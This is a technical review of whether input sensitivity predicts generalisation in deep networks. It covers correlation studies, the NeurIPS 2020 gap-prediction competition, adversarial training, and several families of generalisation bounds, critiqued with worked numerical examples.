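Established techniques for improving test results mostly lowered both sensitivity and test loss. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, had lower sensitivity and test loss than a fully connected network with the same number of parameters (450,000). Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, reduced both sharply. Dherin and colleagues later found that several common regularisers lower geometric complexity too.

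These correlations are unusually high for this field, probably largely because of the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 raises S by a factor of 100 and the loss on misclassified photographs by a factor of about 10. On logarithmic axes, this moves the network along a line of slope one half, the slope the formula predicts. Networks that made identical predictions and differed only in the scale of their logits would therefore show nearly the same correlation.

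The scale varied enormously. In the plot of well-known designs, the axis for the logarithm of the test loss extends to 20. If these are natural logarithms, that is a loss of nearly 500 million, compared with 2.3 for giving each of ten classes an equal chance. Many of the networks started with weights of variance 1, whatever their width. For such networks, Forouzesh and colleagues calculate that sensitivity before training is proportional to (H/2)^M, for M hidden layers of H units. This factor is 3.9 billion for four layers of 500 units and 3.8 billion for five layers of 165. After training, these two designs still had the same sensitivity, and they had the same test loss. The usual ways of setting initial weights adjust them to the width of the layer, which removes the differences in sensitivity before training, so untrained networks would not show the correlation.

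The definition of S is also odd because it averages the changes in the logits over the classes before taking the variance. If noise raises the logit for "cat" by 1 and lowers the logit for "dog" by 1, the average change is zero, although the prediction may change. If noise raises all ten logits by 1, S includes the full change even though the probabilities stay the same. S can therefore represent the changes that affect predictions only if the logits respond to noise independently, as the derivation assumes.

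The correlations were weaker with ordinary networks. For VGG and ResNet designs trained on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of up to 87%, the correlation with test loss was 0.65 for S, 0.41 for the Jacobian norm of the logits, and only 0.12 for the Jacobian norm of the probabilities, the measure in the 2018 study. Novak and colleagues found the probabilities more informative than the logits, but their target was the gap in accuracy, which, unlike the cross-entropy loss, does not depend on the scale of the logits.

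The clearest reversal is in an appendix by Forouzesh and colleagues. For four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but −0.76 with the error rate, so less sensitive networks tended to make more mistakes. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. After that, the correlation between sensitivity and the error rate was close to zero, at 0.09. They take the mismatch as a sign that the networks were miscalibrated. It is also good evidence that a measure that predicts either the test loss or the error rate may not predict the other.

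### Predicting the gap from perturbed training data

A tougher test is to predict the generalisation gap of networks that somebody else has trained. NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, hosted a competition to do this in 2020. Entrants wrote code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was meant to be larger for networks with a larger gap (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers ran the code on networks that the entrants had not seen. The eight tasks contained 550 convolutional networks in total, nearly all with close to perfect training accuracy.

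The scoring rule calculates, for each pair of networks in a task, how much knowing which has the larger measure reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger generalisation gap. The organisers repeated the calculation within groups of networks that shared settings such as depth or learning rate, and kept the lowest value, so that a measure could not score well just by tracking a single setting. On a scale from 0 to 100, a measure that puts 77% of pairs in the right order scores about 22 in the simplest case, where both orders are equally common. A measure that puts 77% in the wrong order gets the same score, because the formula ignores direction.

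The winning entry, described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), multiplied two quantities. The first measures how tightly each class clusters inside the network. The second measures the network's response to perturbation, by averaging pairs of training images from the same class, pixel by pixel, and counting how often the network misclassifies the result.

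Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, argued that testing only an equal mixture of two images discards information. They varied the second image's share from zero to one half and plotted accuracy against it. Their Gi-score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, compares the cumulative area under this curve with that of a network whose accuracy stays at 100%. If one network's accuracy declines steadily from 100% to 60%, while another's drops to 60% at the slightest mixing and stays there, both have the same accuracy on an equal mixture, but their Gi-scores are 0.13 and 0.40 respectively.

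The table gives the competition scores for four measures, all of which use mixtures within a class. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and CINIC-10 is a larger version of CIFAR-10. VGG and NiN (network in network) are two convolutional designs.

| Task | Errors at the midpoint | Winning entry | Gi-score | Gi-score and midpoint combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
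| CIFAR-10, NiN | 14.2 | 25.9 | 30.5 | 33.2 |
| SVHN | 22.8 | 32.1 | 41.8 | 38.1 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 30.3 | 31.8 | 23.0 | 33.8 |
| CINIC-10, without it | 19.5 | 15.9 | 11.5 | 20.3 |
| Flowers | 35.3 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 40.1 |
| Pets | 10.0 | 12.6 | 16.2 | 13.2 |
| Fashion items | 7.8 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Average | 17.5 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 23.6 |

Scores vary far more between tasks than between measures. The winning entry scored 44 on the flowers task and zero on the VGG networks for CIFAR-10, the dataset behind much of the evidence for sensitivity. Schiff and colleagues reached 24.8 on that CIFAR-10 task by averaging two related scores, one based on mixtures of different classes, but the same average scored only 1.6 on one of the CINIC-10 tasks. They also chose their best combination after seeing the results on all eight tasks, so its two-point lead over the winner is weak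 evidence that it is better.

How well sensitivity predicts generalisation depends a good deal on the kind of perturbation. Natekar and Sharma also measured the loss on training images with altered colour, contrast and framing, and this measure scored only 1.5 on the VGG task and 6.6 on SVHN. Their explanation is that an arbitrary change may produce an image unlike any the networks have learned to handle, so that all of them do badly however well they generalise. A step towards another image of the same class is less likely to do this. Schiff and colleagues also tried Gaussian noise and found mixing more predictive. These results cast some doubt on the Jacobian norm as a predictor, because it weights all directions in image space equally and most of those directions move an image towards random noise.

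Researchers can also choose a perturbation that matches the new data. In a separate experiment, Schiff and colleagues trained VGG and ResNet networks and tested them on randomly rotated, shifted or recoloured images. The Gi-score for the same kind of change scored between 15 and 59, and it beat two simpler summaries of accuracy in 14 of 16 cases. A good score is less surprising here because the network's response to the perturbation is nearly what the test measures.

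The competition therefore supports a broader claim than the one about small perturbations. An image halfway to another photograph is far from the original, and the successful measures count classification errors using the training labels, whereas a Jacobian norm needs no labels. Natekar and Sharma also tried a measure closer to sensitivity, which divides the difference between two class scores by its slope in a layer of the network, at mixed images. It averages 22.7 over all eight tasks, slightly above their winning entry, but on the four tasks that decided the competition it averages 13.9, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry.

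### Adversarial training

In all these experiments sensitivity varied as a by-product of other choices, whereas adversarial training reduces it deliberately. At each step the algorithm searches for the small change to a training image that raises the loss most, then trains the network to give the altered image its original label. The resulting networks resist such changes much better, but they usually classify unaltered images less accurately than networks of the same design trained in the ordinary way.

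A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the label is +1 or −1 and two of the input coordinates carry information about it. Coordinate a is also +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time. Coordinate b is +0.1 or −0.1 and always has the same sign as the label. The function 10b is always right but has a slope of 10. The function a has a slope of 1 and is wrong on one new example in ten. If an adversary can move each coordinate by 0.2, b becomes worthless and a is the better choice.

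Even among functions with perfect training accuracy, a less sensitive one can generalise worse. Suppose the input also has thousands of irrelevant coordinates, in which any two examples lie far apart. A function can then follow a in general and still fit every exception in the training set, because a gentle slope is enough to change the answer over a long distance. This function has no training errors and is less sensitive than 10b, but it is wrong on nearly one in ten new examples.

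The distinction between average-case and worst-case sensitivity only partly resolves the conflict. Adversarial training targets the worst case, but with only ten classes, a network cannot have a very small response in the worst direction and a large one on average. A better explanation is that the sweep by Novak and colleagues included no adversarially trained networks. It showed how sensitivity and the gap vary together when training does not deliberately reduce sensitivity, and that relation may not hold when it does. Milder ways of reducing sensitivity can still help, as *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* found with a penalty on the Jacobian.

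This evidence also comes from a narrow range of architectures. The 2018 networks were fully connected, and the competition admitted only networks whose layers form a single chain. Forouzesh and colleagues tested networks up to 34-layer ResNets, and Schiff and colleagues left language models to future work. None of these experiments included a transformer, so new measurements are needed before applying their correlations to large language models.

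## Bounds that divide the input space into cells

If a classifier's behaviour changes little over short distances, its result on a training example is a good guide to its results on new examples nearby. Xu and Mannor called this property algorithmic robustness and used it to derive a generalisation bound in *Robustness and Generalization* (2012). *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to deep networks.

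To apply the bound, we first divide the space of all possible labelled examples into K cells, without looking at the training data. We then train the classifier and measure its loss, which is the penalty for an output, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. We compare the loss on each training example with the loss at every other point in the same cell. The largest of these differences across all cells is ε, so cells without training examples don't affect it.

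If the loss is never more than M, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

gap ≤ ε + M · √[ (2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n ].

The square root, which I will call the cell-count term, is in the bound because we don't know how likely each cell is. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

The proof splits the gap into two sums. Let pₖ be the probability that a new example lands in cell k, and nₖ the number of training examples there. Let Lₖ be the average loss on new examples in the cell, and Tₖ the average loss on its training examples. The true loss is Σ pₖLₖ and the training loss is Σ (nₖ/n)Tₖ, so

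gap = Σ (nₖ/n)(Lₖ − Tₖ) + Σ (pₖ − nₖ/n)Lₖ.

In the sum on the left, each difference is at most ε, so their weighted average is too. The sum on the right is at most M times the total mismatch Σ |pₖ − nₖ/n| between the cells' probabilities and their shares of the sample. The probabilities and the shares each add up to 1, so the total mismatch is twice the total shortfall in the cells that the sample under-represents. We don't know in advance which cells these will be, but there are only 2ᴷ possible sets of cells. The counting argument for a finite list of candidate functions also works for these sets, and it limits the errors in all 2ᴷ estimated probabilities at once. The resulting bound contains the logarithm of the number of sets, which is K ln 2.

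Smaller cells reduce ε but increase the cell-count term. Suppose there is one input between 0 and 1, and the loss is at most 1 and changes by at most 2 per unit of input. With 100 intervals of width 0.01, ε is at most 0.02. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the cell-count term is 0.05, so the bound is 0.07. Three inputs at the same resolution need a million cells, which raises the cell-count term to 4.8. Cubes of side 0.1 reduce that term to 0.15, but ε rises to 0.2 if the loss can change by twice the largest change in any input. Input sensitivity enters the bound because a less sensitive function allows larger cells for the same ε.

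### From the Jacobian to the size of a cell

For the error rate, ε can only be 0 or 1, so a useful bound needs ε to be exactly 0. Sokolić and colleagues achieve this with the input margin, the distance an input must move before its predicted class changes. Suppose the network classifies every training example correctly with an input margin above γ. We cover the inputs with balls of radius γ/2 and split each ball into one cell per class. Any two points in a ball are at most γ apart, so the network also correctly classifies a new cat in the same cell as a training cat. A new dog in that ball belongs to a different cell, and if that cell contains no training dog, the network may misclassify the new one. The cell-count term in the bound accounts for such errors.

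The Jacobian provides a lower limit on γ. If we move in a straight line from x to x′, the output changes by the average Jacobian along the line times the displacement x′ − x. The length of this change is at most L times the distance moved, where L is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the way. To change the predicted class, the correct class must lose its lead of m over some other class. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in the output. Therefore

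input margin ≥ m / (√2 · L).

Because the formula divides the margin by the sensitivity, the guarantee does not depend on the scale of the logits.

Sokolić and colleagues multiply m/L by √2 where they should divide, which doubles the guaranteed distance. A network with one input x and the two scores x and −x shows this. At x = 1, m is 2 and L is √2, and the predicted class changes at x = 0, a distance of 1 away. Dividing m/L by √2 gives this distance, while multiplying gives 2.

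L only has to hold around each training example, out to a distance equal to the input margin. Sokolić and colleagues conclude that a network of any depth and width can generalise well if its Jacobian has a bounded spectral norm near the training data. They also give looser versions that use the Jacobian's largest norm over the whole region spanned by the data, or the product of the layers' norms.

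To limit the number of cells, they assume that the data have a low intrinsic dimension. Photographs of a cup on a turntable, for example, form a one-dimensional curve in the space of all images, because a single number, the angle, determines each photograph. If the data lie on a regular k-dimensional surface, at most (C/ρ)ᵏ balls of radius ρ cover them, where C is a constant that reflects the surface's size and shape. With N classes, the bound becomes

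gap ≤ √[ 2 ln 2 · N · (2C/γ)ᵏ / n ] + √[ 2 ln(1/δ) / n ].

### The cost of covering the space

Without the assumption of low dimension, the bound has no practical use. Each handwritten digit in MNIST has 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range in half gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. The bound falls below 1 only with more training examples than that, and MNIST has 60,000.

The intrinsic dimension must be very low to help. The table gives the cell-count term for 10 classes and 60,000 examples, leaving out the small part that depends on δ. An input margin of C/2 corresponds to 4 balls per dimension, and a margin of C/20 corresponds to 40.

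| Intrinsic dimension | Input margin C/2 | Input margin C/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 154 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 1.6 million |

For dimension 5 and the larger margin, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 balls and 10,240 cells. The resulting bound of 0.49 is not vacuous, but reducing it to 0.1 would require 1.4 million examples. In dimension 10, a bound of 0.1 would require 1.5 billion examples.

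The larger margin is also unrealistic. C is roughly the extent of the data, so every training image would have to keep its class when moved about half that distance in any direction. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) argues that ordinary training cannot be producing large input margins, because if it were, adversarial examples would not be a serious problem. Theorists have proved that linear networks trained on separable data approach the largest possible margin, but Guo and Zhang note that the convergence can be as slow as 1/log t after t training steps. At that rate, the gap left after 1,000 steps takes until step 1,000,000 to halve.

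The bound also depends on the smallest margin in the training set, so one ambiguous photograph can determine the size of every cell. A larger training set is more likely to contain such a photograph, so the bound may fall more slowly than 1/√n, or rise.

Unlike a parameter count, the bound does respond to random labels, because memorising them forces γ down.

This bound depends on the largest spectral norm anywhere in a neighbourhood of every training photograph, so we cannot calculate it from the averages that Novak and colleagues measured. A network can have a low average and still have a very small input margin at some training example.

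### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor recognised the dependence on K as a weakness and left reducing it as an open problem. According to *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022), a 2017 paper claimed to improve on √K, but Qian and colleagues refuted it in 2020, and its authors accepted the refutation. Qian and colleagues also proved that for some data distributions, the error in estimating the cells' probabilities does grow like √K.

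That result concerns the worst distribution, and real data may be much kinder. Images may fall into a small share of the cells, and we can see from the training set which cells they occupy. If T is the number of cells with at least one training example, the new theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ ε + ζ · [ (√2 + 1) · √(T ln(2K/δ) / n) + 2T ln(2K/δ) / n ].

Here ζ is the largest loss of the trained function, whereas M had to bound the loss of every function that training might have produced. K now appears only inside a logarithm.

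The empty cells are the difficult part of the proof, because there may be an enormous number of them and they contain no training examples. Kawaguchi and colleagues bound their total probability instead of estimating each cell's probability separately. All the training examples lie in occupied cells, so the occupied cells' shares of the sample add up to 1. If their true probabilities add up to at least 0.97, the empty cells together have a probability of at most 0.03, however many there are.

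How much this helps depends on T, and Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that T grows only in proportion to ln n, independently of K, if the cells' probabilities, ranked from largest to smallest, fall off exponentially. They also counted T and K on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and several other image datasets, dividing each pixel's range into ten intervals. T was extremely small compared with K in every dataset.

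That comparison is less encouraging than it sounds, because T can never exceed the number of training examples, while K for MNIST is 10⁷⁸⁴ on this grid. The new cell-count term still contains ln(2K/δ), which is about 1,810 when δ = 0.01. With 60,000 examples, the term exceeds 1 once the data occupy four cells. They probably occupy tens of thousands, since two digits share a cell only if all 784 of their pixels fall into the same intervals. If every digit had its own cell, the term would be about 3,700. The old term is about 10³⁹⁰, so the new bound is far smaller but still vacuous.

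Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried a much coarser division. They reduced each image to three numbers, each a random weighted average of its pixels, and divided the space of these numbers into 100 cells. On the real datasets, the training images occupied fewer than 30 of them. With 30 occupied cells and 60,000 examples, the new term is 0.18 and the old one is 0.05, so the formulas don't support Kawaguchi and colleagues' claim that their bound is tighter in this case. The new term would be smaller only if the images occupied at most two cells.

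Either value would be good if ε were small, but with such coarse cells it almost certainly isn't. A weighted average over all the pixels mostly reflects how bright an image is, so a cell contains many dissimilar images of about the same brightness. ε equals 1 if even one cell contains both a training image that the network classifies correctly and a possible image of the same class that it misclassifies. Kawaguchi and colleagues compare only the numbers of cells, since ε is the same in the old and new bounds. They do not report the full bound for any trained network.

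### Using the local behaviour of the trained network

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, criticise the bound's dependence on ε. Because ε is the largest loss difference in any occupied cell, one bad cell can make the whole bound vacuous. They argue that this happens even to the best possible classifier, the Bayes classifier, which always gives the most probable label. Suppose some handwritten digits are ambiguous, and 60% of them are ones and 40% are sevens. The Bayes classifier labels them all as ones and is wrong about the sevens, so a cell that contains both has a loss difference of 1.

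A finite division into cells can avoid this if the cells separate the labels, as they do in the bound by Sokolić and colleagues, so Than and colleagues go too far in stating that no finite division can. All the ambiguous 7s are then errors and all the ambiguous 1s are correct, so the loss is constant in each cell. But the cells have to be chosen before training, and the trained network's decision boundary will usually cut through some of them. Those cells contain both right and wrong answers even if all their examples have the same label, so ε is likely to be 1 for a real network.

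Their remedy is to replace the maximum over cells with an average weighted by the number of training examples in each cell. They prove three bounds, all of which keep a cell-count term like the one in the 2022 theorem:

- The worst-case version adds, to the training error, the average over cells of each cell's largest loss difference.
- The average-case version replaces each cell's largest difference with the average difference between a training example and a random new example in the cell.
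- The mean-loss version drops the training error and uses only the average loss on new examples in each cell.

These theorems apply to the function that training returned and make no assumption about the training algorithm. They assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the loss has an upper limit.

Than and colleagues evaluated the bounds on 20 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, including several Swin Transformers. They chose 10,000 of the 50,000 validation images at random as cell centres and assigned the roughly 1.28 million training images to the cells around these centres. They used the validation images to estimate the loss on new data. The table gives results for four of the classifiers, with δ = 0.01.

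| Classifier | Measured error | 2022 bound | Worst-case version | Average-case version | Mean-loss version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.302 | 1.527 | 1.527 | 0.917 | 0.625 |
| VGG13 | 0.301 | 1.500 | 1.499 | 0.879 | 0.625 |
| ResNet152, newer weights | 0.177 | 1.337 | 1.333 | 0.552 | 0.468 |
| Swin Transformer B, version 2 | 0.159 | 1.345 | 1.342 | 0.551 | 0.444 |

The worst-case version hardly improves on the 2022 bound. Each cell has about 128 training images on average, so nearly every cell contains both correct and incorrect predictions. Smaller cells would reduce this problem, but there would have to be more of them. A smaller experiment with a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 shows the effect:

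| Cells | Training error plus worst-case differences | Cell-count term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 500 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | 2.30 | 2.58 |

The sum is above 1 in every row. Than and colleagues acknowledge that the cell-count term needs further improvement.

The other two versions are below 1 for all 20 ImageNet classifiers, which is unusual for networks of this size. However, both depend on the network's average loss on new examples in each cell, which can't be measured without such examples. The mean-loss version is nearly circular, because with a single cell covering the whole space, its sum would be the true error.

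A set of 50,000 labelled images not used in training can also bound the true error, without a theorem about cells. By ordinary sampling statistics, the true error is, with 99% probability, at most 0.007 above the error measured on those images. For ResNet18 this gives an upper bound of about 0.31, half the 0.625 from the mean-loss version.

Than and colleagues also cite the correlation between their bounds and test accuracy, which is −0.993 for the mean-loss version. This is weak evidence, because that version is essentially an estimate of the test error plus a cell-count term that varies only slightly between classifiers. The vacuous 2022 bound also has a correlation of −0.967, because it contains the training error.

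The average-case version looks more like a measure of sensitivity, since it compares training images with new images in the same cell. We can check whether the cells contribute anything. If an image's cell had no bearing on whether the network classifies it correctly, a training image and a new image from one cell would be like two images drawn at random. Let t be the training error and a the error on new images. The two losses differ when the network gets exactly one of the images wrong, which has probability t(1 − a) + a(1 − t). Without the cell-count term, the average-case version would therefore be

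t + t(1 − a) + a(1 − t).

With the values of t and a that follow from Than and colleagues' results, this formula gives 0.603, 0.564, 0.268 and 0.270 for the four classifiers in the table. The reported values are 0.602, 0.563, 0.267 and 0.270. The two sets agree to within 0.001, so the cells seem to contribute nothing. At this scale, the network's performance on training images is no better a guide to its performance on new images in the same cell than on new images anywhere. This undermines the premise of the approach, at least for cells this large in the space of ImageNet images.

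The estimates can also be too low to serve as upper bounds. For the CIFAR-10 network with 100 cells, the mean-loss version is about 0.03, but the network's measured error is 0.058. The theorem's upper bound can fail with probability at most δ, so the estimated losses are probably too low. Than and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate tends to fall below the true error, and that their bounds are non-vacuous only when they estimate the unknown quantities from an external dataset.

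Their worst-case theorem also has a form that includes input sensitivity directly. If the loss is continuous, it differs within a cell by at most the cell's diameter times the local Lipschitz constant of the loss. The bound then depends on a weighted average of the local constants in cells that contain training examples, instead of one global constant. Than and colleagues report no values of this form for trained networks. The diameter would be an obstacle, because in a cell 10 units across, the local constant must be below 0.1 for the product to be below 1.

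## Bounds that follow a perturbation through the layers

Bounds that divide the input space into cells fail mainly because a space with thousands of dimensions contains too many cells. Other bounds count networks, treating two as the same if their outputs on the training examples are nearly equal. The count then depends on how much the later layers amplify a small change in one layer.

A ReLU layer multiplies the length of a change in its input by at most the spectral norm of its weight matrix. Twenty layers of norm 2 can therefore enlarge a change by a factor of up to 2²⁰, or about a million. With norms of 1.1, the limit is about 6.7.

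A perturbation may grow by much less than the product of the layers' spectral norms. Suppose that each odd-numbered layer doubles the first of two coordinates and halves the second, and each even-numbered layer does the opposite. Every layer has spectral norm 2, but each pair of layers cancels out, so 20 layers return any input with positive coordinates unchanged. The product of the norms is about a million, but the true amplification is 1. The bounds below differ mainly in how they handle such cases.

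### The product of spectral norms, divided by the margin

The best-known bound of this kind comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Let sᵢ be the spectral norm of layer i's weight matrix and bᵢ the sum of the lengths of its rows. Suppose that all n training inputs have length B. Choose a threshold γ and count a training example as correct only if its margin exceeds γ. With high probability, the true error exceeds the training error counted in this way by at most about

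(B / γ√n) · s₁s₂⋯s_L · [Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3)]^(3/2).

This leaves out constants, logarithms and a small term that depends on δ.

The proof builds a finite list of networks such that every allowed network has nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as one on the list. Layer by layer, it replaces each weight matrix with one from a finite set. If the replacement changes layer i's output by εᵢ, the later layers can enlarge the change to εᵢ · sᵢ₊₁⋯s_L. The logarithm of the set's size grows with (bᵢzᵢ/εᵢ)², where zᵢ is the size of the signal entering the layer. The earlier layers may already have enlarged that signal by s₁⋯sᵢ₋₁, and larger norms in the later layers require a smaller εᵢ, so the length of the list depends on the norms of all the other layers too. Dividing the permitted error among the layers to keep the list as short as possible produces the powers 2/3 and 3/2. Standard results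 then convert the length of the list into a Rademacher complexity and a bound on the generalisation gap.

The margin has to be normalised by the product. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with an unnormalised margin would not be valid, because scaling up the logits would make the bound arbitrarily small.

Bartlett and colleagues tested the measure by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with true labels and with random ones. The product of spectral norms tracked the generalisation gap closely, but kept growing after the gap levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels, whereas the normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. By this measure, MNIST was much easier than CIFAR-10, as expected. CIFAR-100 was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, which is less convincing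 because a network can learn to predict CIFAR-100 labels but not random ones.

A bigger problem is that the bound can be large even when the product of the norms is not. A network without constant terms turns an input of length B into scores whose combined length is at most B times the product of the norms, and the margin is at most √2 times that length. B times the product divided by γ is therefore at least 0.7 unless every training example counts as an error, so the remaining factor has to be small. In a network of 20 layers of width 100 that only rotate their inputs, every spectral norm is 1 and every bᵢ is 100, so this factor is 20^1.5 × 100, or 8,944. The bound then falls below 1 only with more than 40 million examples, 200 times the number of weights.

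Bartlett and colleagues showed that if we know only that the product is at most r, the Rademacher complexity of the resulting class grows in proportion to r. A better proof alone therefore cannot remove the product. A better bound needs more information about the trained network.

### Noise that fades, and compression

In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) studied how noise travels through a network. They trained a VGG-19 network on CIFAR-10, added Gaussian noise with 10% of the signal's length at one layer, and tracked it through the later layers. The noise shrank rapidly relative to the signal.

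Noise can shrink relative to the signal as both pass through a layer, because the noise spreads over all directions while the signal lies along the directions that the weights stretch most. Suppose that a layer with 100 inputs multiplies one coordinate by 10 and leaves the other 99 unchanged. A signal of length 1 along the stretched coordinate grows to 10, while random noise of length 0.1 grows only to about 0.14. The noise therefore falls from 10% of the signal to 1.4%. A bound that uses the product of spectral norms also has to cover the opposite case, where the noise lies along the stretched coordinate and the signal along another. The noise would then become as large as the signal.

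Arora and colleagues define a layer's cushion as the length of its output divided by the product of the length of its input and the Frobenius norm of its weights, taking the lowest value over the training set. In the example, the cushion is 0.71 if the signal lies along the favoured coordinate and 0.07 if it lies along another. They define an interlayer cushion in the same way, using the Jacobian of a higher layer with respect to a lower one in place of the weights.

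Large cushions make a network compressible. Before looking at the data, the researchers draw random matrices of +1s and −1s. They then describe each weight matrix by its overlaps with a limited number of these. The resulting error resembles random noise, so the later layers damp it. If the compressed network has q parameters with r possible values each, and its scores on the training set stay within γ of the original network's, the counting argument for a finite list of candidates bounds its true error. That error is at most the original network's training error at margin γ, plus a term of order √(q ln r / n).

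For the trained VGG-19, they report how many parameters seven of the layers effectively need:

| Layer | Actual parameters | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,728 | 1,645 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 644,654 |
| 6 | 589,824 | 3,457,882 |
| 9 | 1,179,648 | 36,921 |
| 12 | 2,359,296 | 22,735 |
| 15 | 2,359,296 | 26,584 |
| 18 | 262,144 | 5,052 |

The later layers compress to between 1% and 3% of their size, but layers 4 and 6 would need more parameters than they have. Even if we leave those two uncompressed, the seven layers need about 830,000 parameters, far more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The bound is therefore vacuous, even though these figures leave out the factors for depth and logarithms. It is still a large improvement on the closest earlier bound, by Bartlett and colleagues, which comes to about 10¹⁵ on the same scale for the same network.

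An AlexNet trained on true labels had larger cushions than one trained on shuffled labels. However, the theorem covers only the compressed network. Extending it to the original would require showing that the cushions are as large on new inputs as on the training data, which Arora and colleagues left for later work.

### Jacobians measured on the training data

Wei and Ma (2019) then gave a bound for the original network in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*. It uses two measurements on the training set: the greatest length t of any input or hidden-layer vector, and the largest spectral norm σ of the Jacobian of any layer with respect to an earlier one. In the zigzag network, σ is 2, although the product of the norms is a million.

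A covering argument needs a set of networks fixed in advance, but σ is known only after training. Wei and Ma therefore build the limits into the loss. Their altered loss equals the ordinary loss where the network stays within the limits, and rises to 1 where it exceeds them by a factor of two. The two losses agree on the training data, and the altered loss is never lower on new data, so a bound on it also bounds the error. Because the altered loss is flat wherever the network is very sensitive, it has a moderate Lipschitz constant over the whole space, which the covering argument requires.

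The theorem requires smooth activation functions because its argument only works if the Jacobian changes gradually. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Wei and Ma sketch a version for ReLU networks, but its bound becomes looser as the inputs to the units approach zero, and in trained networks many of these inputs are close to zero.

The bound grows as a power of the depth instead of exponentially, but the power is high. Its simplified form contains the term r³σ²t/√n for r layers and n examples, where σ and t are at least 1. For 20 layers, r³ is 8,000, so n must exceed 64 million for this term alone to fall below 1.

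Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, arrive at a simpler formula. For D layers of width p and rank r, inputs of length R and a Jacobian of spectral norm at most J on the training inputs, their bound is about

(R · J / γ) · √(D · p · r / n).

The new bound uses the Jacobian instead of the product of norms. When every layer has norm 1, it contains √(Dpr), while the bound by Bartlett and colleagues contains √(D³pr), so the new bound is smaller by a factor of D.

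But if the layers have full rank, Dpr is the number of weights. The first factor cannot fall much below 0.7, for the same reason as before, so the bound is vacuous whenever a full-rank network has more than about twice as many weights as training examples. The bound therefore does not explain why such networks generalise, and it can only help if the weight matrices have low rank.

Another difficulty is that Li and colleagues define the class by requiring the limit J to hold for every allowed setting of the weights. The Jacobian of the trained network may be far smaller than J, but the theorem does not cover replacing J in the formula with the measured value.

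### The all-layer margin

The ordinary margin measures room for error only at the output. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2021) introduced a margin that covers all the layers. An adversary may add a perturbation to each layer's output, scaled by the Euclidean norm of that layer's input. The all-layer margin is the smallest total size of these perturbations that makes the network misclassify the example, where the total size is the square root of the sum of their squared norms.

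A network of 20 layers that each double a single positive number turns an input of 1 into an output of about a million. The output is correct if it is positive. A perturbation δᵢ changes layer i's factor from 2 to 2 + δᵢ. The output is the product of these factors, so the smallest change that stops it being positive is to set one δᵢ to −2 and leave the others at 0. The all-layer margin is therefore 2, and it would still be 2 with 200 layers.

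The proof relies on the stability of this margin. If we change every layer of a network slightly, the all-layer margin changes by at most the root of the sum of the squared changes, with no amplification by later layers. The adversary could already have made those changes, so they save it no more than their own size. The logarithms of the layers' covering numbers therefore simply add up. If Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i and mⱼ is the all-layer margin of training example j, a network without training errors has a true error of at most about

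(Σ Cᵢ / √n) · √(average of 1/mⱼ²) · (ln n)².

The average makes the bound less affected by a single ambiguous photograph. Suppose that 49,999 examples have an all-layer margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.001. A bound based on the smallest margin would contain a factor of 1,000, while the square root of this average is about 4.6.

The all-layer margin is hard to compute because it requires searching over perturbations to every layer. For smooth activation functions, Wei and Ma bound it from below using the output margin, the norms of the hidden-layer outputs and the Jacobians between layers, all measured on the same example. The generalisation bound is still unlikely to be small. For 50,000 examples, (ln n)²/√n is 0.52, so the layer complexities times the square root of the average would have to be below about 2 for the bound to be below 1. For the weight matrices of ordinary networks,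 the complexities alone are usually much larger.

The idea has had more success as a training method. At each step, Wei and Ma perturb all the hidden layers in the direction that raises the loss, then update the weights using the perturbed network. The table shows the lowest validation error during a single run of a 28-layer WideResNet:

| Data | Ordinary training | With perturbed layers |
|---|---|---|
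| CIFAR-10 | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, no data augmentation | 8.28% | 6.47% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.85% | 17.78% |

The researchers changed the training deliberately, so this is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation would be. But the method also changes other properties of the network, and the bound could be far too loose even if the all-layer margin affects generalisation.

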